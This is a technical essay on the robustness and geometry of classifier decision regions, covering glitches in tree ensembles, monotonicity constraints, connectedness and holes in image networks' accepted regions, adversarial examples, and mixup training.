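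Two small trees are enough to produce a glitch. Suppose tree A gives +2 when a feature is at most 0.40 and 0 above that, while tree B gives −1 up to 0.41 and +1 above that. As the feature rises, the total goes from +1 to −1 and back to +1, because tree A lowers it at 0.40 and tree B raises it at 0.41. Chandra and colleagues prove that every glitch in a tree ensemble needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of x. Both thresholds can belong to a single tree that tests the feature twice, although Chandra and colleagues state that they belong to different trees. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not tested this.

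### A bound that doesn't help with trees

A small Lipschitz constant L rules out glitches of large magnitude. If the output can change by at most L per unit of distance, then falling by h takes a distance of at least h/L, and so does rising by h again. The glitch is therefore at least 2h/L wide, and its magnitude is at most h/(2h/L) = L/2. For example, the classifier Yang and colleagues constructed for separated data has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. With r = 1.5, as in the line example, no glitch in its score can have a magnitude above 1/3.

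Tree ensembles don't have a finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound doesn't protect them. At a threshold, their output jumps by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance. A jump alone isn't a glitch, though, because a tree that accepts every number up to 6.5 and rejects the rest changes its output only once.

An ordinary neural network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it may be large or hard to calculate. Even a small constant only limits how quickly the score can change as the input changes. If the score dips just below the cut-off and recovers, the label still flips and flips back.

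### One flip or two

Chandra and colleagues compared glitches with ordinary robustness violations on ijcnn1, a public dataset with 22 features. They used a published model of 60 boosted trees, trained to resist small changes. Around 2,200 random test points, they looked for any change of at most 0.004 that flipped the label, and found one at 258 points. They then checked the training examples within the same distance of each point:

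- At 35 points, nearby training examples had different labels, so a flip was to be expected.
- At 137 points, the nearby examples all had the same label, so the flip was unexpected.
- At 86 points, there weren't two training examples close enough to judge.

Around the same test points, they found only 34 glitches.

A single flip is weak evidence of a fault, because even a perfect model changes its label at the boundary. Checking for monotonicity, the requirement that the output only move in one direction as a feature rises, also gives false alarms. Many correct rules aren't monotonic, including the earlier one for unsafe temperatures. A glitch is more suspicious because the output flips and flips back within a tiny range of one feature, and few correct rules do that.

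This argument is sound, but the experiment only partly supports it. On ijcnn1, most of the flips that could be judged were unexpected, so single flips weren't a bad guide there. The evidence is stronger for a diabetes model with eight features, which had 15 glitches and where 349 of 352 flips were expected. However, the figure of 349 is hard to reconcile with the definition of an expected flip. If the data were spread evenly, a neighbourhood extending 0.004 either way in each of the eight features would contain about 2 in 10¹⁷ of the examples. Real data cluster, but finding two oppositely labelled examples in such a small neighbourhood hundreds of times suggests that the experiment used a looser definition of "nearby". Chandra and colleagues also don't report how many of the glitches were themselves expected from the training labels.

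Some flips match the training data. In one ijcnn1 example, the labels of nearby training points change and change back as the feature rises, as the model's output does. The pattern may be real, in which case the model is right to reproduce it, or it may come from a mislabelled training example. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which.

Searching for glitches also misses many errors. On a web-spam model trained for robustness, Chandra and colleagues found 333 unexpected flips near test points but no glitches. A misplaced boundary produces a single flip, however many inputs it mislabels, so a model without glitches may still be fragile.

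### Searching a whole model

Chandra and colleagues built a search tool called Vikriti, which extends the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. Vikriti has to find all three inputs of a glitch, with no known input to start from, so it uses three copies of the variables. The inputs must match on every feature but one, and the label must flip at the middle input and flip back at the third.

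Deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even if every tree has a depth of only 4. Checking a proposed glitch is easy because it only requires running the model on three inputs. To show that finding one can be hard, Chandra and colleagues turn a logic puzzle into a tree ensemble, as Kantchelian and colleagues did. The puzzle has m conditions, each of which holds if at least one of its three statements is true.

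They give each condition two trees and add a control feature, r. The first tree checks the condition only when r is low, and the second only when r is high. A tree outputs 1 if it checks its condition and the condition holds, and 0 otherwise. The trees have depth 4 because they use one test for r and three for the statements.

As r rises, the total starts at the number of conditions that hold, drops to 0 and returns to the same number. Chandra and colleagues make this canyon slightly less than 1 wide. With ten conditions and a width of 0.95, its magnitude can reach 10.5 if all ten conditions can hold at once, but otherwise can't exceed 9.5. A fast method for deciding whether any glitch has a magnitude above 10 would therefore also solve the puzzle.

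The proof doesn't cover shallower trees. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues studied a related problem called sensitivity in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026). A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone, by any amount, can flip the label. They prove that deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature is NP-hard, even when each tree has a single test.

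Chandra and colleagues ran Vikriti on 15 models and limited each search to 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. For seven of the models, the table shows how long Vikriti took to find a glitch of magnitude above 0.001 and how long it took to find the largest one. The last column comes from separate searches of each feature.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Time to find a glitch | Time to find the largest | Features with a glitch |
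|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 60 | 3 | 22 | 3 seconds | Over the limit | 11 |
| ijcnn1, trained for robustness | 60 | 8 | 22 | 12 seconds | 7 minutes | 12 |
| Web spam, trained for robustness | 100 | 8 | 76 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 68 |
| Bankruptcy | 200 | 5 | 16 | 8 seconds | Over the limit | 16 |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 21 | 4 minutes | 74 minutes | 19 |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 | 6 minutes | 61 minutes | 3 |
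| Largest model, ordinary training | 1,000 | 4 | 357 | 2 minutes | Over the limit | 249 |

A search that runs out of time returns the largest glitch it has found so far. For the cancer model, Chandra and colleagues report a magnitude of 0.1, far below the 26 in their own example. Either the search stopped well short of the maximum or the reported magnitudes use a different scale, so they shouldn't be compared with the worked examples above.

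### Could a patient have these measurements?

No patient could have the exact measurements in the cancer example. The standard error of the radius is −0.6, but a standard error can't be negative. The "worst" area, which scikit-learn defines as the mean of the three largest values, is 653.59, but it can't be smaller than the mean area of all the nuclei, which is 698.8.

The glitch could still affect a real patient. A tree ensemble gives the same output throughout a box, and the solver returns one point from that box. If the model's lowest threshold for the standard error were 0.2, −0.6 and 0.15 would lead to the same leaves and the same glitch. Chandra and colleagues don't report whether the box contains any possible measurements. They also don't say whether the oncologists saw the other 21 values or only the curve for mean concave points.

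Many glitches in the web-spam model lie away from real inputs. Vikriti found none near 7,600 sampled test points, but a search of the whole input space found glitches in 68 of the 76 features. These glitches may never matter in normal use, but they could if the inputs change over time or an attacker can choose them.

Varshney and colleagues found the same problem with sensitivity. On handwritten digits, an unrestricted search returned two meaningless blobs that the model labelled 3 and 8. When they steered the search towards the training data, it found a recognisable 3 that the model labelled 8 after changes to 20 pixels. They steered it by favouring feature values that are common in the training data and by excluding boxes that contain no training examples. Across their two-class models, using both methods together cut the average distance from the data to the nearest counterexample box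 from 0.57 to 0.17.

The first method would discourage a standard error of −0.6. But it treats features as independent, so it could still combine a common value for worst area with a mean area larger than that value. The second method can exclude such combinations. Varshney and colleagues haven't reported using either method for glitches, but both should fit into Vikriti's program, which has the same basis as the programs these methods use.

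A single example doesn't show whether the model has one such thin box or thousands, so it would also help to know how much of the input space is affected. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that counts the regions where a model is sensitive.

### Monotonicity constraints

An engineer who knows that the output should never fall as a feature rises can require this during training. This monotonicity constraint removes every glitch in that feature. XGBoost and the similar programs LightGBM and CatBoost enforce it by restricting the tests and leaf values that each new tree may use. *Prediction Rule Reshaping* (2018) describes a method that adjusts a random forest's leaf values after training.

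A program can easily prove that a constrained model obeys the rule by checking each tree separately, because if no tree's output falls as the feature rises, the sum of the outputs doesn't fall either. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this method to a model of 100 trees that predicts sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Checking the whole ensemble took 480 seconds, but checking each tree took less than a second. The method can fail for an unconstrained model, because some trees' outputs may fall while the total still rises.

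*Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) describes a tool that automatically checks the monotonicity of tree ensembles, and uses it to verify XGBoost models trained on a simple artificial dataset. Chandra and colleagues later wrote that no such tool was known. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a test for other kinds of model. The test fits a decision tree to the model's predictions and uses the tree to find likely violations.

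Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much the constraints worsen the performance of models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies. The table averages the results for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Ranking ability is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Probability error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

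| Dataset | Training examples | Features constrained | Loss of ranking ability | Increase in probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

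The constraints reduced performance very little on the two largest datasets. They reduced it most for the Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 features with only a moderate amount of data. On the Taiwanese data, they also removed dips in predicted risk as repayment delays grew longer, a kind of reversal that can become a glitch.

Constraints in the wrong direction did much more damage. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints in XGBoost, ranking ability fell by an average of 8.6%, and by 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. Koklev therefore recommends leaving a feature unconstrained if its effect is unclear or may reverse, as the effect of age often does.

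Mean concave points is a good candidate for a constraint, because doctors know which way it should affect the prediction. But the constraint would only make the model's answers consistent. The model could satisfy it by labelling all three inputs in the example benign, which would remove the glitch without detecting the cancer. A constraint would also prevent the model from learning a real reversal that the training data support.

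Constraints also leave some gaps that involve several features. In the "gap on the line" model from the previous section, the total can only fall as x₁ rises and can only rise as x₂ rises, so the model is monotone in both features and has no glitches for Vikriti to find. It still rejects part of the straight line between the two accepted training points. Both features increase along that line, but they move the total in opposite directions. Monotonicity rules out a gap only on paths where every changing feature moves the output in the same direction.

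## Image networks whose regions look connected and free of holes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. They suggested that these errors occur in pockets that are extremely rare but close to nearly every image, much as there are fractions close to every number on a line. If so, an image network's accepted set would be full of tiny gaps.

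*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that should tell positive numbers from negative ones but gives every fraction the wrong label. A number picked at random from the line is almost certainly not a fraction, so the classifier passes any random test. Yet every number has fractions, and therefore errors, arbitrarily close to it. It is less clear what could produce such a pattern in a trained network. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. Belkin and colleagues' theorem shows that wrong training labels could also produce it, but networks have adversarial examples even when the labels are correct.

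### Errors that fill broad directions

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, although Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the first paper. In their view, networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker changes every pixel by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

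ε · m · n

In a linear classifier with 784 pixels and weights of size 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 3.9 in total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.14. Adversarial examples can therefore exist even when the boundary is flat and there are no pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's loss, then changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases it. With changes of 0.25 per pixel on handwritten digits, a deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered test images and a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9%. Changing each pixel by about one grey level made GoogLeNet, a large image network, mislabel a photograph.

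They also moved one image of a 4 along the attack direction and recorded the network's scores. The scores changed nearly linearly, and the label was wrong over a wide stretch of the path. Broad regions of error would also help explain why different models make the same mistakes. When the deep network and the linear classifier both mislabelled an attacked image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. If the errors lay in pockets at precise locations, the two models would be unlikely to agree so often.

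A single line through one image can't rule out pockets elsewhere, and the networks aren't exactly linear over the distance of an attack. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding exactly where a line crosses from one piece to the next. Ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay in different pieces, and lines in the attack direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. This contradicts an assumption of the linear explanation, but broad regions of error are still possible because a score can bend many times without changing sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that rough linearity would explain both why adversarial examples are common and why a simple attack finds them. Geometric arguments like the one for concentric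 spheres explain only why they are common.

### When a score can't dip below zero between two images

A continuous score can rule out a gap between two accepted images if they are close enough together. Suppose the classifier accepts an input when its score f is positive. Two accepted images have scores a and b and lie a distance d apart, and f has Lipschitz constant L. At a point on the segment between them, a distance t from the first image,

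f ≥ a − Lt and f ≥ b − L(d − t)

Since f is at least as large as both right-hand sides, it is at least as large as their average:

f ≥ (a + b − Ld) / 2

The classifier therefore accepts the whole segment whenever Ld is less than a + b.

Take a = b = 2 and L = 1. If the images are 3 apart, the score is at least 0.5 everywhere between them, so there is no gap on the segment. If they are 5 apart, the lower bound is −0.5, so a gap is possible. A score that falls as fast as possible from both ends reaches −0.5 in the middle, and the classifier rejects everything between 2 and 3 units along the segment. Another score with the same Lipschitz constant could stay at 2 throughout, so a negative bound doesn't prove that a gap exists.

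The first image has a robust radius of at least a/L, and the second has one of at least b/L. The bound rules out a gap when a/L + b/L is greater than d, which means the two guaranteed neighbourhoods overlap.

Tree ensembles have no such bound because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Bringing two accepted points closer together doesn't rule out a rejected point between them. If the thresholds in the two-tree "gap on the line" model were 0.499 and 0.501, the model would accept (0.498, 0.498) and (0.502, 0.502), which are less than 0.006 apart, and still reject the point halfway between them.

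For large networks, the bound holds but may be useless. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, could stretch a change in its input. The product of these limits gives a Lipschitz constant of at most about 790,000. Even if two images each had a score of 10, a constant that large would guarantee that the segment between them stays in the same region only if they were less than 0.00003 apart. The true constant may be much smaller, since the product assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can.

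*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) compares the two kinds of score more formally, using Radon total variation, a measure of how sharply a function bends across all directions. It corresponds to the smallest weights that a very wide network with one hidden layer would need to produce the function. For a score of one feature that is level at both ends, it equals the total change in slope. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width ε has a slope of 1/ε. The slope changes by that amount at the bottom and again at the top, so the total is 2/ε. This is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a tree's sudden jump.

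Kumar proves that the measure is infinite for a single decision tree with any number of features. With several features, replacing each threshold with a ramp or a smooth S-shaped curve usually leaves the measure infinite. Blurring the whole tree makes the measure finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

A network can still accept exactly the same inputs as a tree. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite variation that reaches a fixed cut-off inside a chosen box and nowhere else. Reversing the sign of that score would give a network that rejects only the box. Continuity therefore doesn't prevent a network from having a box-shaped gap, and only experiments can show whether trained networks have gaps.

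### Paths between images with the same label

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths that stay inside one region of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if its label is wrong, changes it slightly to restore the label. It then repeats this on each half until all the sampled points on the path have the right label.

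They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two ordinary photographs with the same label
- a photograph and an adversarial example, made from a differently labelled picture, that the network gave the photograph's label
- a photograph and random noise, altered until the network gave it the photograph's label

The algorithm found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight. For the second kind of pair, the paths suggest that an attack that gets a picture of a dog labelled "puma" moves it into the same region as real pictures of pumas. If the altered picture had landed in an isolated pocket of "puma" inside the dog region, no path labelled "puma" would have connected it to a real picture of a puma.

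The third result shows how far these regions extend beyond recognisable images. This agrees with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that most of the images a network accepts lie in an unsupported region.

Testing a thousand pairs could still miss a small separate piece. If 0.1% of the images with a given label lay in such a piece, about 0.2% of random pairs would have no path between them, and 1,000 random pairs would have about a 13% chance of including none of these. The algorithm also checks only sampled points, so a path could cross a very thin rejected strip unnoticed.

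Straight lines between images of the same class also often stay inside that class's region. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. They drew a line between every pair of correctly labelled test ships, and 89% of the lines stayed in the "ship" region. Each ship had such lines to at least 220 others, and a chain of these lines joined every pair. They describe the region as star-shaped, but these counts don't show that it contains a single point with straight lines to all the others, as that term requires.

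Their task was easier than ImageNet, because there were two labels and the network received only 200 numbers summarising each image. But they checked the lines more carefully. They point out that the Lipschitz constant shows how closely samples on a line must be spaced to locate the boundaries. With the segment bound, such samples could even prove that the classifier accepts everything between two neighbouring samples, if their scores are a and b and they are less than (a + b)/L apart.

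Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, found similar results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Of 25 pairs of images from the same class, 19 were joined by a straight line that stayed in the class's region, and the other six by a curved path that did. Some images on the six straight lines that left the region looked almost the same as correctly labelled images on the curved paths. The sample is small, and Gu and Borovykh call for more experiments.

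However, the regions are not convex. Fawzi and colleagues found that, for ImageNet networks, a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually lost it, although a blend of that many images may not have a correct label anyway.

Fawzi and colleagues' measurements also help explain how a straight line between two images can stay inside a region even though a tiny adversarial change can move an image out of it. They found that the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, which were largely the same for different images. They then measured what share of the length of various changes lay along the 200 most curved directions. For one network, the share was 0.64 for adversarial changes, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Moving from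 one image to another therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the network is vulnerable.

### Networks too narrow to have separate regions

For some networks, connectedness follows from the architecture. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every decision region is connected under three conditions:

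- No hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, so no layer loses more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, always increasing and able to produce any number.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer. There, flat cuts bound the set of points that receive a given label, so the set is connected. It stays connected when traced back through each layer, because the activation function is reversible and each point in the narrower layer corresponds to a connected flat set of points in the layer before it.

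The third condition excludes ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network that meets the other two conditions but has a disconnected region. The width condition can't be loosened either. In an experiment with two input features, a network with two hidden units could produce only connected regions, but three units were enough for a disconnected one.

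They regard connectedness as a possible weakness, because the correct region may be in several pieces. They showed this with a single handwritten 1, rotated by different angles. One class contained images tilted by 15 to 20 degrees either way, and the other contained nearly upright ones. The tilted class should therefore be in two pieces. But the trained network connected the two pieces with a path along which it classified every image as tilted with 99% confidence, including one that looked upright. A connected region can thus wrongly include images that a correctly split region would exclude.

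Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove a related result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity. A network with only two labels then can't have a hole in its accepted set, since the hole would be a bounded piece of the rejected region. But real inputs lie in a bounded box, and inside that box the accepted set can still be in several pieces.

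Neither theorem explains the ImageNet results, because ResNet-50's first layer is wider than its input. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, and that layer outputs about 800,000. Beise and colleagues also found that the width limit made no practical difference on MNIST and two similar datasets, where networks much narrower than the input could still fit every training label. The evidence that large image networks have connected regions is therefore experimental.

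### Filling loops through four images

A region can be connected and still have a hole. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün tested for holes by trying to stretch a surface across a loop without leaving the region. If the loop encircles a hole, any surface stretched across the loop must pass through the hole and therefore leave the region.

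They began with four images to which a network gave the same label and joined them in a ring, using Fawzi and colleagues' method to find the four paths. They kept this loop fixed and built the surface inside it in four steps:

1. Blend the four images to make a first patch. At the centre of the patch, each image contributes a quarter.
2. Check the label at a grid of points on the patch. If every point has the right label, accept the patch.
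3. Otherwise, divide the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, alter it slightly until the label is right.
4. Repeat this for each smaller patch. Once a patch's corners are within half a grey level of each other, accept it if all four have the right label.

The distance in the last step is an average over all pixels and colours. The procedure could subdivide a patch at most 14 times. If any patches still failed at that point, Swaminathan and Akgün counted the loop as unresolved.

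They tested six ImageNet networks with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. All 6,000 loops passed, and none needed more than ten levels of subdivision. (For 61 of them, Swaminathan and Akgün had to replace images or repeat runs because of invalid images or missing files.)

| Network | Loops filled | Filled by the first patch alone | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
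| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

On average, the first patch, a plain blend of the four images, was enough for only 23% of the loops. In the other 77%, the blend had the wrong label somewhere, but the procedure found another patch that avoided the wrong labels. This supports the earlier caution about fragmentation on planes.

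The percentages depend on which images make up the loop and the order in which they are joined. Swaminathan and Akgün reordered the same four images for two of the networks, and in about a fifth of the classes this changed whether the first patch was enough. The differences between networks in the table may therefore partly reflect the choice of images.

### Checking that the procedure can fail

These results would mean little if the procedure filled every loop regardless of what the region looked like, so Swaminathan and Akgün compared trained networks with untrained ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a small network twice from different starting weights, reaching about 68% accuracy each time. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks.

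An untrained network with random weights gave the same label to every test image. Subtracting each class's average score before choosing the highest one produced a variety of labels. With this adjustment, the loop-filling procedure filled only 877 of 1,520 loops. A typical loop in the untrained networks needed about 7.5 times as many patches and nearly ten times as many corrections as one in the trained networks. On the first patch, about 7% of sampled points had the right label, compared with 82% for the trained networks.

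The other 643 loops may or may not surround holes, because the procedure could have stopped before finding a surface that exists. The subtraction also changed the regions of the untrained networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

A second check used an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two of the input's 3,072 numbers, and the other 3,070 could take any value. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, a loop around it remained unresolved, with 14,732 patches still failing at the last level, while a loop that didn't go around it passed with a single patch. The program's original success flag was positive for both loops, so Swaminathan and Akgün added the rule about unresolved patches.

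When the hole was made smaller, the procedure detected it at radii of 4, 1 and 0.5 grey levels but missed it at 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. So it can detect holes of this shape down to about its own resolution. Learned regions may contain holes with more complicated shapes, for which the limit could be different.

### What the filled surfaces could have missed

Half a grey level is a fine resolution for viewing a picture, but not for studying attacks. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by that amount moves the picture a straight-line distance of about 0.76 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet with a change only about twice that size. Many different digital images are also less than half a grey level apart on the averaged scale. Changing one value in a CIFAR image by a full grey level moves the image by only 0.018 grey levels on that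 scale.

A finer resolution requires much more work. When Swaminathan and Akgün reduced the limit from 1 grey level to 0.125, the average number of patches rose about 36-fold for the 112 loops that passed at every setting. At 0.125, 118 of the 121 loops they tried passed. In the other three, the procedure couldn't correct a wrongly labelled point, but that doesn't prove there was a hole.

The procedure also checks only sampled points. In a denser check of two surfaces, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label. The other six were all inside patches that the procedure had accepted because they were small, after checking only their corners. Those surfaces therefore leave the region in places. A slightly different surface might avoid the errors, but proving this would require formally verifying every point on it.

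The images on a surface also don't have to look natural. Some are blends of four photographs, and the procedure allows pixel values that no stored image could have. If the region included only realistic photographs, it could be in several pieces or have holes that these surfaces cross.

Loops also detect only one kind of hole. In three dimensions, a loop catches on an endless pole but slips off a ball. In 150,528 dimensions, a loop catches only on something that extends in all but two of them, like the artificial hole in the control. A loop would slip off isolated pockets like those Szegedy and colleagues suggested, and a path could go around them, so neither Fawzi and colleagues' paths nor these surfaces rule out such pockets.

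### Fragile regions without holes

The networks in these experiments can be very easy to fool, even though the tests found no separate pieces or holes. ResNet-50 passed the test on every loop, but Sutton and colleagues' attacks fooled a network of this type on nearly all the pictures it had labelled correctly. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's connected "ship" region, one image was 0.178 from the boundary, but the nearest error that a common type of attack had found for it was 0.494 away.

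A region can be connected and free of holes even if every input in it is close to the boundary. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 numbers and a classifier accepts it whenever the first number is between −0.01 and 0.01. The accepted region is a thin slab that extends without limit in the other 999 directions. It has no holes, and the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it, however far apart they are. But no accepted input has a robust radius above 0.01, because changing the first number by that much is enough to leave the slab.

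A real network's region is more complicated, but Fawzi and colleagues' measurements suggest that it also has a few vulnerable directions and many safe ones. To make such a region more robust, training would have to push its outer boundary further from the images rather than fill holes.

The loops may even have been easier to fill because tiny changes to an image can alter these networks' labels. To correct a wrongly labelled point, Swaminathan and Akgün used a version of DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, to push the point into the desired class. In three surfaces they examined in detail, no correction moved a point by more than about 0.05 grey levels. In a more robust network, wrongly labelled blends would probably need larger corrections, and some loops might be harder to fill. The experiments didn't include networks trained to resist attacks, so this remains untested.

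### "Holes" in a network's activations

Gebhart and Schrater (2019), *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, uses "hole" to mean a loss of information inside a network, not a hole in the accepted set, so its title does not contradict these results. Gebhart and Schrater represent the signals passing through a network as it processes one image as a graph, in which each unit is a point and each connection is a line. The strength of a line is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the connection's weight. If a unit's output is zero, its outgoing lines have zero strength and effectively disappear, which is the loss of information they call a hole.

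They add the lines to the graph from strongest to weakest and record when separate groups of units join. They say the same approach could also find holes and voids in the graph, but they leave these out because their meaning for classification is less clear.

On small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the resulting patterns differed between ordinary and adversarial images. Gebhart and Schrater used them to detect adversarial images and to recover the original label much more often than by chance. This may help detect attacks, but a unit with zero output doesn't imply that the network rejects any input. A unit could output zero for every image in a class while the network labelled all of them correctly. The graph would then have a hole in Gebhart and Schrater's sense, but the accepted set could still be connected, with no holes.

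## Training on blends of examples

If a model goes wrong between its training examples, an obvious remedy is to train it on the points in between. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed a simple way to do this. At each step, the computer picks two training examples at random, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and averages both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

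Each label y is a row of numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Blending two images means averaging them pixel by pixel. A setting called α controls the weights in the average. If α is 1, all weights are equally likely, and a smaller α keeps most blends close to one of the two originals.

In the line example, blending the accepted point 5 with the rejected point 8 at λ = 0.7 gives the input 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, with a label of 70% "accept" and 30% "reject". An even blend of 2 and 4 gives 3, with a label of 100% "accept" because both originals are accepted. Mixup therefore trains the model to accept 3, which the model with the gap rejected.

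Other pairs also produce blends at 3, including some pairs that contain the rejected point. If all pairs and weights are equally likely, the average label at 3 is still about 96% "accept", and it drops below 50% only at 5.99. A model that fitted these averages would have no gap between 1 and 5, but the robust radius around the point at 5 would be at most 0.99, compared with 1.5 under the nearest-neighbour rule. No blend falls below 1, so the model's answers there would depend on how it extrapolates.

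### What the blends enforce

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes the blends as covering the straight segments between all pairs of training examples. If a network fits them, its predicted probabilities change at a constant rate along each segment, so they can't fall and then rise again. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by counting how often a network gave a blend a label that neither original had. The network trained with mixup did this less often than an ordinary one.

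However, few of these segments lie within one class. Two random CIFAR-10 images have the same label about one time in ten, and two ImageNet images about one time in a thousand. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues blended only images of the same class, the best test error was 5.2%, the same as with ordinary training, compared with 4.2% for full mixup. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from blending across classes rather than from filling gaps within them.

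Mixup may also prevent gaps that wrong labels cause. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. An ordinary network fitted nearly all of the random labels and ended with a test error of 16.6%. With strong blending, the network failed to fit 86% of the random labels and ended with a test error of 6.4%.

### A perfect fit can still be fragile

Suppose one pixel happens to have a value of 0 in every accepted image and 0.02 in every rejected one. A model could ignore the rest of the picture and set the probability of "accept" to

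1 − (pixel value) / 0.02

This model fits every blend exactly. If a blend is 70% accepted image and 30% rejected image, the pixel has a value of 0.006 and the model's answer is 70% "accept". Yet changing that one pixel by just over 0.01 flips the model's label for any training image. Training on blends can't correct this, because the model makes no errors on them.

Real networks may have a similar weakness. Blends move along the differences between images, and Fawzi and colleagues found that these differences mostly avoid the directions in which a network is vulnerable. They measured this in an ordinary network, however, and mixup could change which directions are vulnerable. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which extends the method to blends of a network's internal activities, also says that blending covers only "some directions around data points" and shouldn't be expected to stop attacks in every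 direction.

### Weak attacks and strong attacks

In the original tests, mixup made ImageNet networks more robust to a single-step attack but gave almost no protection against a ten-step one. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues let the attacks change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. Under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, the error was 90.7% for an ordinary network and 75.2% for one trained with mixup. They described the mixup network as 2.7 times as robust, because it got 24.8% of the attacked images right instead of 9.3%. When the attack took ten smaller steps and recalculated the best direction each time, the errors were 99.9% for the ordinary network and 99.6% for the mixup one.

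*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the first result. It shows that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties, some of which depend on how steeply the score changes at each training example. For two-class logistic regression and some ReLU networks, once the model fits the training labels, this approximate loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under the worst input change of a certain size. Making the mixup loss small therefore also keeps the approximate loss under such a change small.

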